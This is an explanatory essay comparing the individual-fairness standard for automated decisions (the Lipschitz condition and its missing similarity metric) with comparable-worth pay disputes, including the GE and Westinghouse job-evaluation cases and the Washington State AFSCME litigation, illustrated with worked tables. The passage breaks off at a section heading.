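# Choosing who counts as similar: individual fairness and the comparable worth disputes

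## Treating similar people similarly, and paying equal jobs equally

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and university admission. It requires a system to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. To apply it, someone must first supply a similarity metric, a function that gives every pair of people a distance, which is small if they deserve similar treatment. Computer scientists have worked on individual fairness since 2011 and still have no agreed way to obtain this metric.

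Employers, unions and courts faced a closely related problem decades earlier. Comparable worth, or pay equity, is the principle that an employer should pay different jobs equally when they have equal value. Anyone who claims that a nurse's job is worth as much as an electrician's needs a scale that can measure both. Employers and consultants built such scales, and people have fought over them ever since. Those disputes provide evidence on who gets to choose the measure, whether it can be learned from data or from people's judgements, and how interested parties skew it in their favour.

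### The fairness condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed the standard in *Fairness Through Awareness* with online advertising in mind. Their running example, from a newspaper report, was a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", so that the bank Capital One could decide which credit card to show each visitor. A system like this can steer members of a minority toward worse cards even without a column for race, because browsing history, address and shopping habits often reveal it.

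A more familiar remedy, statistical parity, requires each outcome to go to the same share of the minority as of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues thought this too weak on its own. A firm that wants to discriminate can interview the right number of minority candidates, deliberately pick weak ones, and then cite their poor showing as a reason to hire nobody from the group. The interview rates are equal, but the group's strong candidates never get an interview. The paper's rule therefore compares pairs of people rather than groups.

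In the simplest case there are two outcomes, approve and refuse. The classifier M is randomized: it gives each person x a set of probabilities, written Mx, and the system then draws x's outcome at random according to those probabilities. The distance d(x, y) belongs to one task only, since two people can be alike as borrowers and quite unlike as patients. A separate distance D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For every pair of people, the classifier must satisfy

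D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Under this rule, called the Lipschitz condition, the difference in treatment between two people may not exceed the distance between them. The name comes from the mathematical term for functions whose output cannot change too fast as the input changes. Some versions multiply the distance by a constant, which only changes the units. A common choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each outcome. With two outcomes, such as approval and denial, this is the gap between their chances of approval.

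Randomizing decisions lets treatment change gradually. A lender that instead approves everyone above a cutoff score gives the applicant just above it an approval probability of 1 and the applicant just below it a probability of 0, the largest possible gap between two nearly identical people.

A classifier can meet the condition uselessly by giving everyone the same chance of each outcome. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function L(x, a), the decision maker's loss from giving outcome a to person x. The system uses the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. Finding it means solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

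### A worked example

Suppose a lender approves x with probability 0.7, and d(x, y) = 0.1. Then y's chance of approval must be between 0.6 and 0.8. If the distance is 0.6 instead, y's chance can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

The loss function comes in when the lender can choose both probabilities. Let it believe that x will repay and y will not. For a cautious lender, approving y costs 5 and refusing x costs 1. For an eager lender the costs are the other way round. The cheapest plans that satisfy the condition are these:

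| d(x, y) | Cautious lender's chances for x and y | Eager lender's chances for x and y | Expected loss, either lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 and 0 | 1 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

At a distance of 0.1, the cautious lender refuses almost everybody and the eager lender approves almost everybody. Both are individually fair, because the condition limits how differently a lender treats x and y, not how well it treats them.

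The top and bottom rows matter most. If d = 0 for every pair, the lender must treat everybody identically, whatever it knows about them. If d = 1 for every pair, it may do anything, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The mathematics works equally well with either metric, or with a bigot's metric that puts every member of a minority at distance 1 from everybody else, so whether the rule is fair depends almost entirely on the choice of d.

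Dwork and colleagues themselves describe a subtler case, in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population and the metric follows credit scores. Most of the minority falls into a low-score cluster with an equal number of people from the majority, and the metric puts this cluster far from everyone else. A lender that wants no minority customers can then show the whole cluster a hostile advertisement. It loses most of the minority but keeps most of the majority, without breaking the condition, because the people it treats differently are far apart under the metric.

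### The missing metric

Dwork and colleagues hoped the metric would express the truth about who is similar to whom or, failing that, society's best current approximation. It would be public and open to revision, and a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. They conceded that justifying access to the metric is "one of the most challenging aspects" of the framework, but pointed to rough metrics already in use, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admission. Machine learning might build part of a better one, at least for pairs of people from the same group. They expected to need human insight for pairs from different groups, which are the pairs that matter in a discrimination complaint.

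There is also the sheer number of judgements. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs.

Eight years later, *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) said of individual fairness that the need for a metric for each task "has prevented its use in practice". *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes a bottleneck that has kept the approach from wide adoption, even in personalised medicine, where a correction for a whole group would defeat the purpose. One of its examples is software that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the metric should measure how alike two X-rays are in their signs of pneumonia. Specialists could judge this for some pairs but hardly for a whole population, and the images alone do not settle which kind of likeness counts. Both papers propose ways to learn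 the metric from people's answers, so the researchers had some reason to stress the gap, but the 2011 paper had already admitted it without offering such a remedy.

### How employers rate jobs

Job evaluation is a procedure for setting pay by rating the content of jobs, regardless of who holds them. Large firms needed it because they fill many jobs from within, which leaves no outside wage to copy, and because the biggest employer in a town sets the going rate itself. A committee of the US National Research Council described the usual procedure in the early 1980s, in the National Academies' *Wage-Adjustment Approaches to Overcoming Discrimination*. The firm writes a description of each job. Raters then score the description on several compensable factors, which are features the firm accepts as reasons for higher pay. The firm uses the total score, sometimes along with other information, to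 put the job in a pay class.

A point plan carries out this procedure with explicit arithmetic. Each factor has a scale of levels, each level is worth a number of points, and a weight sets how much the factor contributes to the total. The usual factors are skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions.

A recent plan shows the workings. The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, published it with the European Commission. EIGE's *EU-wide guidelines on gender-neutral job evaluation and classification* (2026) divide the four factors into 14 subfactors. For "interpersonal and communication skills", level 1 means sharing simple information clearly and politely, and level 5 means leading communication strategies and influencing decisions. Committee members first rate a job privately, then meet to agree on one level for each subfactor. A job can score at most 1,200 points.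 Take a payroll officer and an IT support technician, a pair that EIGE uses to illustrate work of equal value, and give them invented ratings:

| Factor | Weight | Most points possible | Payroll officer | IT support technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 40% | 480 | 288 | 384 |
| Responsibility | 35% | 420 | 336 | 168 |
| Effort | 15% | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| Working conditions | 10% | 120 | 24 | 60 |
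| Total | 100% | 1,200 | 720 | 720 |

The technician's job requires more skill and the payroll officer's carries more responsibility, but their total points are equal. If the distance between two jobs is the difference in their total points, the distance here is 0.

That result depends on the weights, which EIGE offers only as an illustration. With every rating unchanged, raising the weight on skills to 50% and cutting the weight on responsibility to 25% would give the technician's job 768 points and the payroll officer's 696. Setting skills at 30% and responsibility at 45% would give the payroll officer's job 744 points and the technician's 672. Either change would put the jobs in different pay groups in EIGE's worksheet, which sorts totals into ten bands of about 120 points.

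The National Academies committee noted that some plans measure skill by the schooling a job requires and others by the experience it takes to become fully trained. Clerical jobs tend to need a good deal of schooling and little training on the job, while craft jobs tend to need the reverse. Women held most of the clerical jobs and men most of the craft jobs, so the choice of measure could effectively decide a discrimination case before anyone rated the jobs.

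### Equal work and work of equal value

American law borrowed its test for equal work from these plans. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 forbids employers to pay women less than men for equal work on jobs that require equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar working conditions. The first draft of the bill mentioned only skill. Industry witnesses complained that this was vague and asked Congress to use the language of job evaluation. One witness represented Corning Glass Works, whose own plan had the four factors that Congress then wrote into the Act.

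Eleven years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied those words in *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974). Between 1925 and 1930 Corning had started a night shift at plants in New York and Pennsylvania. Women had always done the inspecting, but state law barred them from night work, so Corning recruited men, who would not accept women's pay. The men got 53 cents an hour, while the women on the day shift got 20 to 30. Part of the gap remained into the late 1960s, by which time everyone on the night shift also received a separate premium for working nights.

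Corning argued that night work did not take place under "similar working conditions". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because, in job evaluation, the phrase covers surroundings, such as fumes, and physical hazards, but not the time of day. Corning's own job evaluation plans had always rated day and night inspection as equal. The Court also rejected the company's appeal to the market. It found that the men's rate was higher because men would not work for what women were paid, and that the difference was illegal even though it made economic sense.

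Equal work does not have to be identical. The night inspectors did some extra packing, lifting and cleaning, but the appeals court thought it too minor to matter. The test covers only jobs that are substantially the same, however, so it doesn't help a payroll officer who earns less than an IT technician. The principle of comparable worth would help her, because it requires only that the two jobs be equal on some accepted measure of value. Supporters proposed using the employer's point plan as that measure. They would compare what each job pays with what its points imply, then check whether the underpaid jobs are mostly women's.

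The National Academies committee accepted the objection that no true scale of job value exists, and doubted that one ever would, but concluded that comparable worth does not need one. Which features of a job deserve pay is a value judgement that differs between industries and even between firms. Under comparable worth, an employer only has to reward the features it has chosen as much in women's jobs as in men's. It can cite supply and demand to justify unequal pay only if it has openly included them in its pay formula. This makes the principle modest but also vulnerable, since an employer can choose factors that suit it.

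Congress also barred employers from correcting an Equal Pay Act violation by cutting anyone's wage, so they must raise the lower rate. The Lipschitz condition has no such rule, so the cautious lender in the example above could bring its treatment of x and y within the permitted distance by refusing x nine times in ten.

### Where the comparison stops

Once jobs have points, the employer needs a pay line, an equation that turns points into money. If every point adds €2 to monthly pay, two jobs that are 50 points apart differ by €100. A straight pay line therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition, with €2 a point as the constant. It is stricter than the condition, which only limits the difference in pay, while the line fixes it. Pay grades break the condition because pay jumps at each grade boundary. In EIGE's example, the midpoint of the lowest grade is €1,800 a month and each grade pays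 15% more than the one below, so the next midpoint is €2,070. A job one point short of the boundary therefore has a midpoint €270 lower than a job just over it, much as an applicant just under a lender's cutoff is refused a loan that a slightly stronger applicant gets.

Job evaluation differs from individual fairness in two ways that limit how far lessons from one apply to the other. First, it rates jobs rather than the people in them. EIGE tells committees not to score a job as needing a degree just because the person in it has one, and an employer may still pay two people in the same grade differently for performance. A lender therefore cannot use a point plan to measure how alike two applicants are. Second, job evaluation takes less work per person, because a committee can spend an afternoon on one job description and apply the result to hundreds of workers, while each new loan applicant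 is a new case.

Job evaluation also sets pay, whereas individual fairness constrains probabilities. A worker who learns her colleague's salary and both jobs' points can check whether the gap is too wide. A refused loan applicant cannot tell from one decision whether her chance of approval was 0.6 or 0.1, so she cannot check whether the lender kept to the condition without access to the probabilities inside the system.

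## Westinghouse: equal job points, unequal pay

The women and the union who sued the Westinghouse Electric Corporation, an American maker of electrical equipment, said it had underpaid women's jobs by its own measure since the 1930s. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recorded their account in *International Union of Elec., Radio and Mach. Workers v. Westinghouse Elec. Corp* (1980).

Westinghouse described how it set wages in a 1939 manual. The company gave every factory job a point rating for the knowledge and training it required, its specific demands and its responsibilities. The points determined the job's labor grade, and a "key sheet" listed the hourly wage for each grade. The plaintiffs said that the company paid women's jobs less than men's jobs with the same points, and the judges quoted the manual in support of this claim.

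At the plant in Trenton, New Jersey, each job at the time was allegedly held by only one sex. Women worked on the assembly lines and in quality control, while men worked as janitors, forklift operators, warehousemen and craftsmen. An inspector's job and a janitor's job could therefore have the same points but different wages. The lower rate applied to the job, so a man who took a woman's job would have earned the same as the women beside him. As a result, the Equal Pay Act did not cover the arrangement.

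Employers of the period defended lower pay for women mainly by arguing that women cost more to employ and would work for less. Blumrosen's *Wage Discrimination, Job Segregation, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act* (1979) recounts industry witnesses making both arguments to Congress before it passed the Equal Pay Act. Neither argument shows that the work itself is worth less, and a point plan is supposed to value the work.

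Extra cost can be a fair reason for unequal pay if someone measures it. The National War Labor Board, which controlled wage increases during the Second World War, let one employer pay women 4.5 cents an hour less because they had an extra rest period. But it rejected the common practice of automatically paying women less and told employers to show that women's output cost more.

### General Electric's two-thirds rule

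General Electric (GE), Westinghouse's main competitor, gave each job points for the usual four factors, without regard to sex. When GE converted points into pay, its manual set the rate for women operators at "two-thirds the value for the adult male worker".

To illustrate the size of this reduction with invented figures, suppose men earn 17 cents an hour plus a fifth of a cent for each point. A male laborer whose job has 100 points earns 37 cents. A woman whose job has 190 points would earn 55 cents on the men's scale, but two-thirds of that is just under 37 cents, so her job pays slightly less than his despite having almost twice the points. The real rates had the same effect. Blumrosen quotes the War Labor Board's 1945 report on GE and Westinghouse, according to which "all but a small fraction of the women's jobs" paid substantially less than male common labor. Many of those jobs, perhaps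 most, clearly took more skill, mental aptitude and responsibility.

The Board had been slow to deal with this. It applied equal pay mainly to women who took over men's jobs during the war. For jobs that women had always done, it presumed the existing rates were correct unless someone could show an inequity within the plant. When the employer and the union both asked for a lower women's rate, the Board agreed, as in a 1942 Westinghouse case. Many unions backed equal pay for the women who replaced soldiers partly so that the men would not come home to find their jobs reclassified at a woman's wage.

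An employer's own ratings were good evidence against the presumption because they showed what the company thought the women's jobs required. According to the encyclopedia entry *Equal Pay Act*, the Board ordered GE and Westinghouse in 1945 to increase women's pay by four cents an hour and to set aside another two cents an hour for upgrading women's jobs, in the first case to raise the issue of comparable worth. On a men's rate of 60 cents, GE's rule took away 20 cents, so a four-cent increase would have restored only a fifth of the discount. The war ended soon afterwards. Both companies openly kept separate rates for men and women until 1963, according to the International Union of Electrical Workers (IUE), which represented workers at both.

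### One pay scale, thirteen grades

After Congress passed the Equal Pay Act in 1963, both companies merged their men's and women's rates into one schedule. According to the IUE's records, on which Blumrosen relies, they put all the women's rates below the lowest men's rate, even where their own evaluations had given the jobs equal points.

In the Trenton case, the Third Circuit dates the change to 1965, when Westinghouse issued a single key sheet that did not mention sex. The plaintiffs said the company also increased the number of grades from nine to thirteen and generally put women's jobs in lower grades than the men's jobs that used to correspond to them. For example, a women's job and a men's job that had both been in grade 2 could end up in grades 2 and 6, respectively. The plaintiffs' staffing records for November 1975 show 183 people in the four lowest grades, all but one of them women.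 Those four grades held 85% of the women in the plant.

Ordinary pay raises would not have closed the gap. Suppose a men's job pays 60 cents and a women's job with equal points pays 40. A flat raise of 6 cents for both jobs leaves the gap at 20 cents, and a 10% raise widens it to 22 cents, because the jobs then pay 66 and 44 cents.

Most of this evidence comes from the IUE, which was suing Westinghouse, including the claim that 43% of the women in its plants still earned less than common laborers in the late 1970s. The plaintiffs conceded that some jobs had changed since the 1930s and that the company had adjusted some rates. It remained unclear how much of the 1975 gap was left over from the old discount. The discount itself is much harder to doubt, at least at GE, whose manual states it.

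### The appeals court's ruling

The workers sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. They did not try to prove that women and men at Trenton did the same work, so the trial court ruled against them on this claim before any trial. It relied on the Bennett Amendment, a provision of Title VII that refers to the Equal Pay Act. The court held that sex discrimination in pay violates Title VII only if it also violates the Equal Pay Act, which meant Westinghouse would win even if everything the women said was true.

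The Third Circuit reversed the ruling. Judge A. Leon Higginbotham Jr. pointed out that Westinghouse clearly could not have set up job classifications that paid one group less because of its race or religion. He concluded that Congress had not meant to let employers deliberately do to women what they could not do to Black, Jewish or Catholic workers. Judge Van Dusen dissented, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The ruling settled what Title VII covers, but the plaintiffs still had to prove their facts.

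The women accepted the points Westinghouse had given their jobs, but complained that the company had deliberately ignored those points when it set pay. A judge therefore did not have to decide what an assembler's work was worth. The same ratings helped to settle disputes out of court. Blumrosen reports that the IUE negotiated upgrades for women's jobs at both companies on the basis of evaluations. Any part of a pay gap that came from a real difference in job content stayed.

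### A point plan is a similarity metric

A few lines of algebra connect individual fairness and comparable worth, though Dwork and colleagues do not discuss pay plans and neither Blumrosen nor the court uses the mathematics of distances.

Write a job's scores on the compensable factors as a list x, and the weights on those factors as a list w. The job's total, the sum of its weighted scores, is w·x, and the distance between jobs x and y is

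d(x, y) = |w·(x − y)|

Dwork and colleagues require only that a similarity metric is never negative, is the same in both directions, and puts everyone at distance zero from themselves. Two different individuals may also be at distance zero from each other. The difference in job points meets these conditions.

It is also a special case of the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that weights features, and combinations of features, by a matrix K. Researchers often use it when they learn a metric from data. Its formula is

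d(x, y) = √((x − y)′K(x − y))

where the prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row. Squaring the difference in points gives (x − y)′ww′(x − y), so a point plan is the Mahalanobis distance with K = ww′. The entry of K for any two factors is the product of their weights. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, because a single list of numbers generates all of it. A general K allows many more ways to compare two jobs, and a point plan uses only the simplest.

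For pay, the measure of unequal treatment is the difference in wages. A straight pay line sets the wage at p(x) = a + b(w·x), where a is a base rate and b is the money paid for each point. Subtracting one wage from another removes a and leaves

|p(x) − p(y)| = b · d(x, y)

This is the Lipschitz condition, with the slope b as the constant, like the €2 a point in the earlier example.

GE's rule violates the individual fairness condition. It pays p(x) to a man whose job has a given point total and two-thirds of p(x) to a woman whose job has the same total. The jobs are at distance zero, so the condition allows no difference in pay, but the woman earns a third less than the man. A larger constant does not help, since any constant times zero is zero. Any lower schedule for women also violates the condition wherever a women's job and a men's job have equal points.

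The women's rates rise by two-thirds of b for each point, well within the limit. The men's rates, compared with each other, also stay within it. An auditor who never compared a women's job with a men's job would therefore find nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues expected comparisons across groups to need human judgement, and here the company had already made them when it rated all its jobs on one set of points.

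The 1965 change is harder to detect. With a single key sheet, pay follows grade again, so the company passes if the auditor measures distance in the new grades. If the plaintiffs were right about how Westinghouse assigned those grades, the company fails when the auditor uses the old points, because the discount is now in the grades instead of the pay rates. General Motors had made a similar change after hearings before the War Labor Board, when it replaced the job categories "male" and "female" with "heavy" and "light" and kept paying women less. An auditor therefore needs the ratings from before anyone adjusted them to fit the pay.

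### What the weights decide

Two invented jobs show how far the weights can move pay. Job A scores 4 on skill, 2 on responsibility and 1 on working conditions, where a higher score means harsher conditions. Job B scores 3, 1 and 5 on the same factors. Both jobs are paid on the earlier pay line, 17 cents an hour plus 0.2 cents per point.

| Weights on skill, responsibility and conditions | Points for A | Points for B | Distance | Hourly pay for A | Hourly pay for B |
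|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10 | 270 | 230 | 40 | 71 cents | 63 cents |
| 40, 20, 15 | 215 | 215 | 0 | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| 40, 20, 40 | 240 | 340 | 100 | 65 cents | 85 cents |

Job A is one level higher on skill and one level higher on responsibility, while job B is four levels higher on conditions. A therefore ranks above B whenever the weights on skill and responsibility add up to more than four times the weight on conditions. The last two rows differ only in the conditions weight, and raising it from 15 to 40 moves B from a tie to 20 cents ahead.

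All three rows satisfy the Lipschitz condition with the same constant, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

Suppose women do job A and men do job B. Under the middle weights, GE's two-thirds rule would pay the women 40 cents and the men 60. Under the bottom weights, with no rule about women, the women get 65 cents and the men 85. The gap is 20 cents either way. The first employer's manual contains written proof that it discounts women's pay, while the second employer can say, perhaps sincerely, that it values people who put up with harsh conditions. The Trenton plaintiffs could rely on Westinghouse's points because they objected to how the company turned points into pay. Workers who object to the weights have no such measure to rely on, and an employer that derives its weights from existing pay may unintentionally build an old discount into them.

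### Different jobs at distance zero

In the middle row of the table, two unlike jobs are at distance zero, as the payroll officer and the technician were under EIGE's weights. A scores 40 points more for skill and 20 more for responsibility, and B scores 60 more for its harsher conditions, so their totals are equal and don't show these differences.

The differences cancel because some entries of K combine two different factors. Without those entries, the differences could not offset one another, and the distance between A and B would be √(40² + 20² + 60²), or about 75 points. In a plan with more factors, there are more ways for high scores on some factors to offset low scores on others.

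Anyone setting pay wants this. The National Academies committee regarded making unlike jobs commensurable as the main purpose of job evaluation. But the zero means only that the employer should pay the two jobs the same, not that someone who does job A could do job B. Pay points therefore suit setting pay but not deciding whom to transfer. The total also rests on a hidden judgement, which some workers might reject, that enough heat and noise can make up for any amount of skill.

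Publishing the factor scores and weights along with the total would at least let workers see which differences had cancelled out. From the total alone, a worker in job B cannot tell whether the company considers her job skilled or just unpleasant.

### Separate plans for shop and office

Many firms had one plan, with its own weights, for factory jobs, another for office jobs and often a third for executives. The National Academies committee gave two explanations. Employers first built plans for factories, using factors such as shop knowledge, responsibility for equipment, strength and hazards, and only later drew up plans for offices. Many people also believed that the kinds of work were too different to share factors. Manual dexterity, for instance, matters in most factory jobs and some office jobs, but people do not normally think it important for a manager.

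Some of these differences are easy to handle in one plan. If a scale for working conditions puts every office job at the lowest level, it will separate only the factory jobs from one another, and the committee saw no harm in that. Responsibility is harder because a single scale would have to distinguish a senior manager from a junior one and also one machine operator from another. The committee did not know whether anyone could write such a scale. Its members disagreed about whether one plan could serve a whole firm. Many thought that a given level of a factor should be worth the same everywhere, because that is what comparable worth means.

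Two plans amount to two metrics, each covering only its own jobs. Suppose job A is in the office, where the weights are 50, 30 and 10, and job B is in the shop, where they are 40, 20 and 40. The firm's records give A 270 points and B 340, but the two scores are in different units. On the office plan B would have only 230 points, 40 fewer than A. On the shop plan A would have 240, 100 fewer than B. Unless the firm has a formula for converting one score into the other, which the committee found to be rare, the distance between A and B is undefined, so the Lipschitz condition does not limit the difference in their pay.

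Women held a large share of office jobs and few shop or executive jobs, so separate plans ruled out many of the comparisons that a pay discrimination claim would need. The plans had this effect without any rule about sex, and perhaps without anyone intending it. At Trenton, the company rated everyone's job on the same points and then paid the women less, which left a record that the women could take to court. An office clerk at a firm with separate plans has no equal point totals to use as evidence. She would first have to get someone to rate her job and a machinist's on the same plan, and the firm could then dispute the choice of plan.

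Some people suggested extending the plans that firms used for technical jobs to all workers, since those jobs fell somewhere between the shop and the office. Some large firms and state governments already used a single plan for all their workers, and the U.S. Department of Labor described every occupation in the economy with one set of factors.

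## Washington State: a government measures its jobs and does not pay by the result

In 1974 a consultant rated men's and women's jobs for Washington State on a single plan and concluded that the state paid women's jobs about a fifth less than men's jobs with similar ratings. The state kept setting pay by its old method for another decade, and its employees eventually asked the courts whether an employer that has rated its jobs must base pay on the ratings.

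### The Willis study

The request came from Norm Schut, who ran the Washington Federation of State Employees, a union. In November 1973 he wrote to Governor Dan Evans that the state's two personnel boards were copying the private sector's discrimination against women. Evans replied that the state would have to reverse any such bias. The boards compared some jobs themselves and reported in January 1974 that differences in job worth could not fully explain the pay gaps. Evans then hired the consulting firm Norman Willis & Associates. The District Court for the Western District of Washington, which later heard the dispute, set out this history in *American Federation of State v. Washington* (1983).

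State officials made most of the choices. Representatives of the two boards picked 121 job classes, 59 of them at least 70% male and 62 at least 70% female, and the state's side also chose the 70% cutoff. The evaluation committee, made up mainly of representatives of state agencies and institutions, set each score by consensus. This made it hard for the state to argue later that an opponent had rigged the measure.

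The plan had four factors, which the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees v. State of Washington* (1985) lists with their maximum points: 280 for knowledge and skills, 160 for accountability, 140 for mental demands and 20 for working conditions. Heat, danger and dirt could therefore earn a job about 3% of the total, against 10% in EIGE's example. (Some jobs later scored more than 600, so these maximums cannot have applied throughout.)

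Willis reported that women's job classes earned about 20% less than men's with the same points. The gap was wider for more demanding jobs. Men's pay was 125% of women's at 100 points and 135% at 450 points. Evans told reporters in December 1974 that the state had two pay lines, one for jobs held mostly by men and one for jobs held mostly by women.

GE also had two pay lines, but its manual prescribed the discount for women's jobs. Washington had no such rule. Every two years it surveyed the wages of about 2,700 public and private employers, and the personnel boards held hearings and recommended salaries on that basis. The governor then submitted a budget to the legislature, which set the pay. If discrimination lowered the women's line, much of that effect probably came from the wages other employers paid.

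### Three pairs of jobs

The first and third pairs below come from *Comparable Worth, Part 2* (1984), which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published to attack the scheme. The second comes from *Pioneers in Pay Equity*, a history of the dispute from the Washington Secretary of State.

| Jobs | Points | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver and laundry worker | 97 and 97 | $1,574 and $1,114 a month |
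| Traffic guide and Secretary III | 89 and 210 | The guide earned slightly more |
| Computer systems analyst and registered nurse | 426 and 573 | Analysts earned 56% more in the outside market |

The truck driver and the laundry worker are at distance zero under the state's job evaluation, but the laundry worker's job paid 29% less. The traffic guide, essentially a parking attendant, needed little more than a driver's license, while the secretary needed a high school diploma, two years' experience and skills ranging from shorthand to managing an office.

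The state also did not pay by points among jobs held mostly by the same sex. Warehouse workers and truck drivers, both mostly men, scored 97 points, but the warehouse workers earned $148 a month less in 1985, according to GAO's *Pay Equity* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress. Two mostly female jobs with 187 points, computer input scheduler and administrative assistant, differed in pay by $144 a month. Differences like these could favour anybody, whereas the 20% gap that Willis measured across 121 job classes disadvantaged women.

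### Nine years of reports

In 1975 the two personnel directors calculated the cost of raising every class's pay to the average for men's classes with the same points. Women's classes would have needed about ten times as much money as men's. Willis rated 85 more classes in 1976 and produced a formula for turning points into pay. Evans included $7 million in his last budget for a first round of raises.

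His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, the state's first woman governor, took the money out although the state had a surplus, and compared the idea to mixing "apples with pumpkins and a can of worms". In 1977 the legislature told the personnel agencies to draw up a second salary schedule showing the extra pay that comparable worth would require. Legislators had this schedule before them in 1978, 1980 and 1982 but did not fund it. Ray changed her mind in 1980 and told legislators that the gap had grown because the state gave raises as percentages.

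Helen Remick, an affirmative action director at the University of Washington, analysed the study early on and later testified for both sides. *The Case of Comparable Worth in Washington State* (Remick, 1986) attributes the delay to several causes, including the state's economy, turnover in key posts and the lack of anyone clearly responsible. Being the first to conduct such a study also slowed the state down.

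In 1983, after the unions had sued, the legislature finally required the state to achieve comparable worth for all jobs by June 30, 1993. It appropriated $1.5 million, enough to give each eligible worker $8.33 a month.

### The Bennett Amendment and the Oregon jail guards

By then the U.S. Supreme Court had settled what the Bennett Amendment meant. Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah had offered it in 1964 as a technical fix to reconcile Title VII with the Equal Pay Act. It lets an employer pay men and women differently where the Equal Pay Act "authorized" the difference. That Act contains a rule, equal pay for equal work, and four exceptions: seniority, merit, quantity or quality of production, and any factor other than sex. If the amendment brought the whole Act into Title VII, a woman could sue over pay only if some man did equal work. If it brought in only the exceptions, she could sue even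 when no man did.

The Third Circuit had allowed such a claim in the Westinghouse case. In 1981 the Supreme Court narrowly took the same view in *County of Washington v. Gunther*, a case about a county in Oregon. Four women who guarded prisoners at its jail earned less than the male guards. The trial court found that the work was not equal, because the men supervised more prisoners and the women did some clerical work. The women also claimed that the county had paid them less than its own job evaluation indicated, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could pursue this claim under Title VII.

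The justices said the case did not involve comparable worth, because the guards did not ask a court to decide what their jobs were worth. They also declined to define how far such lawsuits could go. Education Week's *Court Rejects Washington State Pay-Equity Ruling* (1985) reported that experts thought the decision was too narrow to guide similar suits.

### The 1983 ruling

In July 1982 the Washington federation and its parent union, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), sued on behalf of about 15,500 people in mostly female job classes. The unions' lead lawyer, Winn Newman, had earlier won settlements from Westinghouse as the electrical workers' attorney.

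Judge Jack Tanner treated the case as another *Gunther*. He called it a "failure to pay" case and said that he did not have to judge the worth of any job, because the state had already done so. He found both kinds of discrimination that Title VII recognizes. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group without a good enough business reason, whatever the employer intended. Disparate treatment is deliberate. As evidence of intent, he cited the pay gap that the state had knowingly left in place, officials' statements that it was unfair, and the state's separate "male" and "female" job advertisements, which ran until 1973. He thought that legislators who asked for comparable worth schedules must have known that employees would be entitled to the money.

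Tanner ordered immediate raises, and back pay from September 1979. He rejected the legislature's ten-year timetable and the state's plea that it could not afford a faster one. The Washington Secretary of State gives the estimated cost as $840 million.

Christine Gregoire, the deputy attorney general who defended the state and later became its governor, had argued that the state paid market rates and should not be penalized for exploring a new theory. She also attacked the scores, doubting that anyone could say objectively whether it was worse for a nurse to put her hand in vomit or for a mechanic to put his in axle grease. According to the Heritage Foundation, Tanner would not hear an expert who was ready to criticise Willis's methods, so his ruling rested on a measure that the state had not had a full chance to contest.

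### The 1985 reversal

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the ruling in September 1985. Anthony Kennedy, who joined the Supreme Court in 1988, wrote the opinion.

He dealt first with disparate impact. Earlier plaintiffs had used this theory against single, clearly defined rules, such as a minimum height or a required diploma. Washington set salaries through surveys, hearings, budget proposals and votes, and the judges held that this process was not a single practice of that kind. The unions therefore had to prove intent.

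To prove intent, a plaintiff must show that the employer chose a policy at least partly because it hurts women, not just that the employer knew it would. AFSCME argued that the state perpetuated women's low pay by copying a market that undervalued them. Kennedy answered that the state had not created the market's inequality and that Title VII did not require the state to remove it. "Neither law nor logic deems the free market system a suspect enterprise," he wrote. He considered a job's value to the employer only one influence on its wage, along with the supply of willing workers and the strength of unions.

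The court accepted that pay for unlike jobs might be relevant to motive, but it also wanted independent evidence of discrimination, which the study could not provide. It found the old job advertisements too isolated, and none of the named plaintiffs had testified about specific incidents.

Finally, AFSCME argued that the state had committed itself by commissioning the study. Kennedy rejected this because a rule that turned studies into obligations would penalize employers for conducting them. He also reasoned that a study's results depend on the number and type of factors and on the points available for each, so another study could come out differently. An employer may take that into account, along with market conditions and bargaining demands.

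The point about rival studies is fair in general, since evaluators do disagree, but it applies less well to Washington, which had kept Willis's method through several updates and by 1982 had extended it to 284 classes. The worry about penalizing studies is more persuasive. According to *The Economics of Comparable Worth* (Killingsworth, 1990), about 30 state governments had at least begun job evaluation studies by the end of the 1980s, and more than a dozen had changed pay to match jobs' assessed worth more closely. Nobody can say how many would have started if Tanner's ruling had stood, but a legislature that expected a bill for $840 million might well have chosen not to commission a study.

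Kennedy's opinion distinguished Washington's case from *Gunther*, reasoning that an employer that adopts an evaluation system must apply it consistently. Washington had not adopted Willis's points for anybody, as the truck drivers and warehouse workers show. But adopting a system did not always bind an employer. In the 1970s the University of Northern Iowa put its mostly female clerical workers and mostly male physical plant workers in the same labor grade, with equal points, and paid the plant workers more. In *Christensen v. Iowa* (1977), which Killingsworth recounts, another appeals court accepted the university's explanation that the two groups earned different wages elsewhere.

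### The case for market pay

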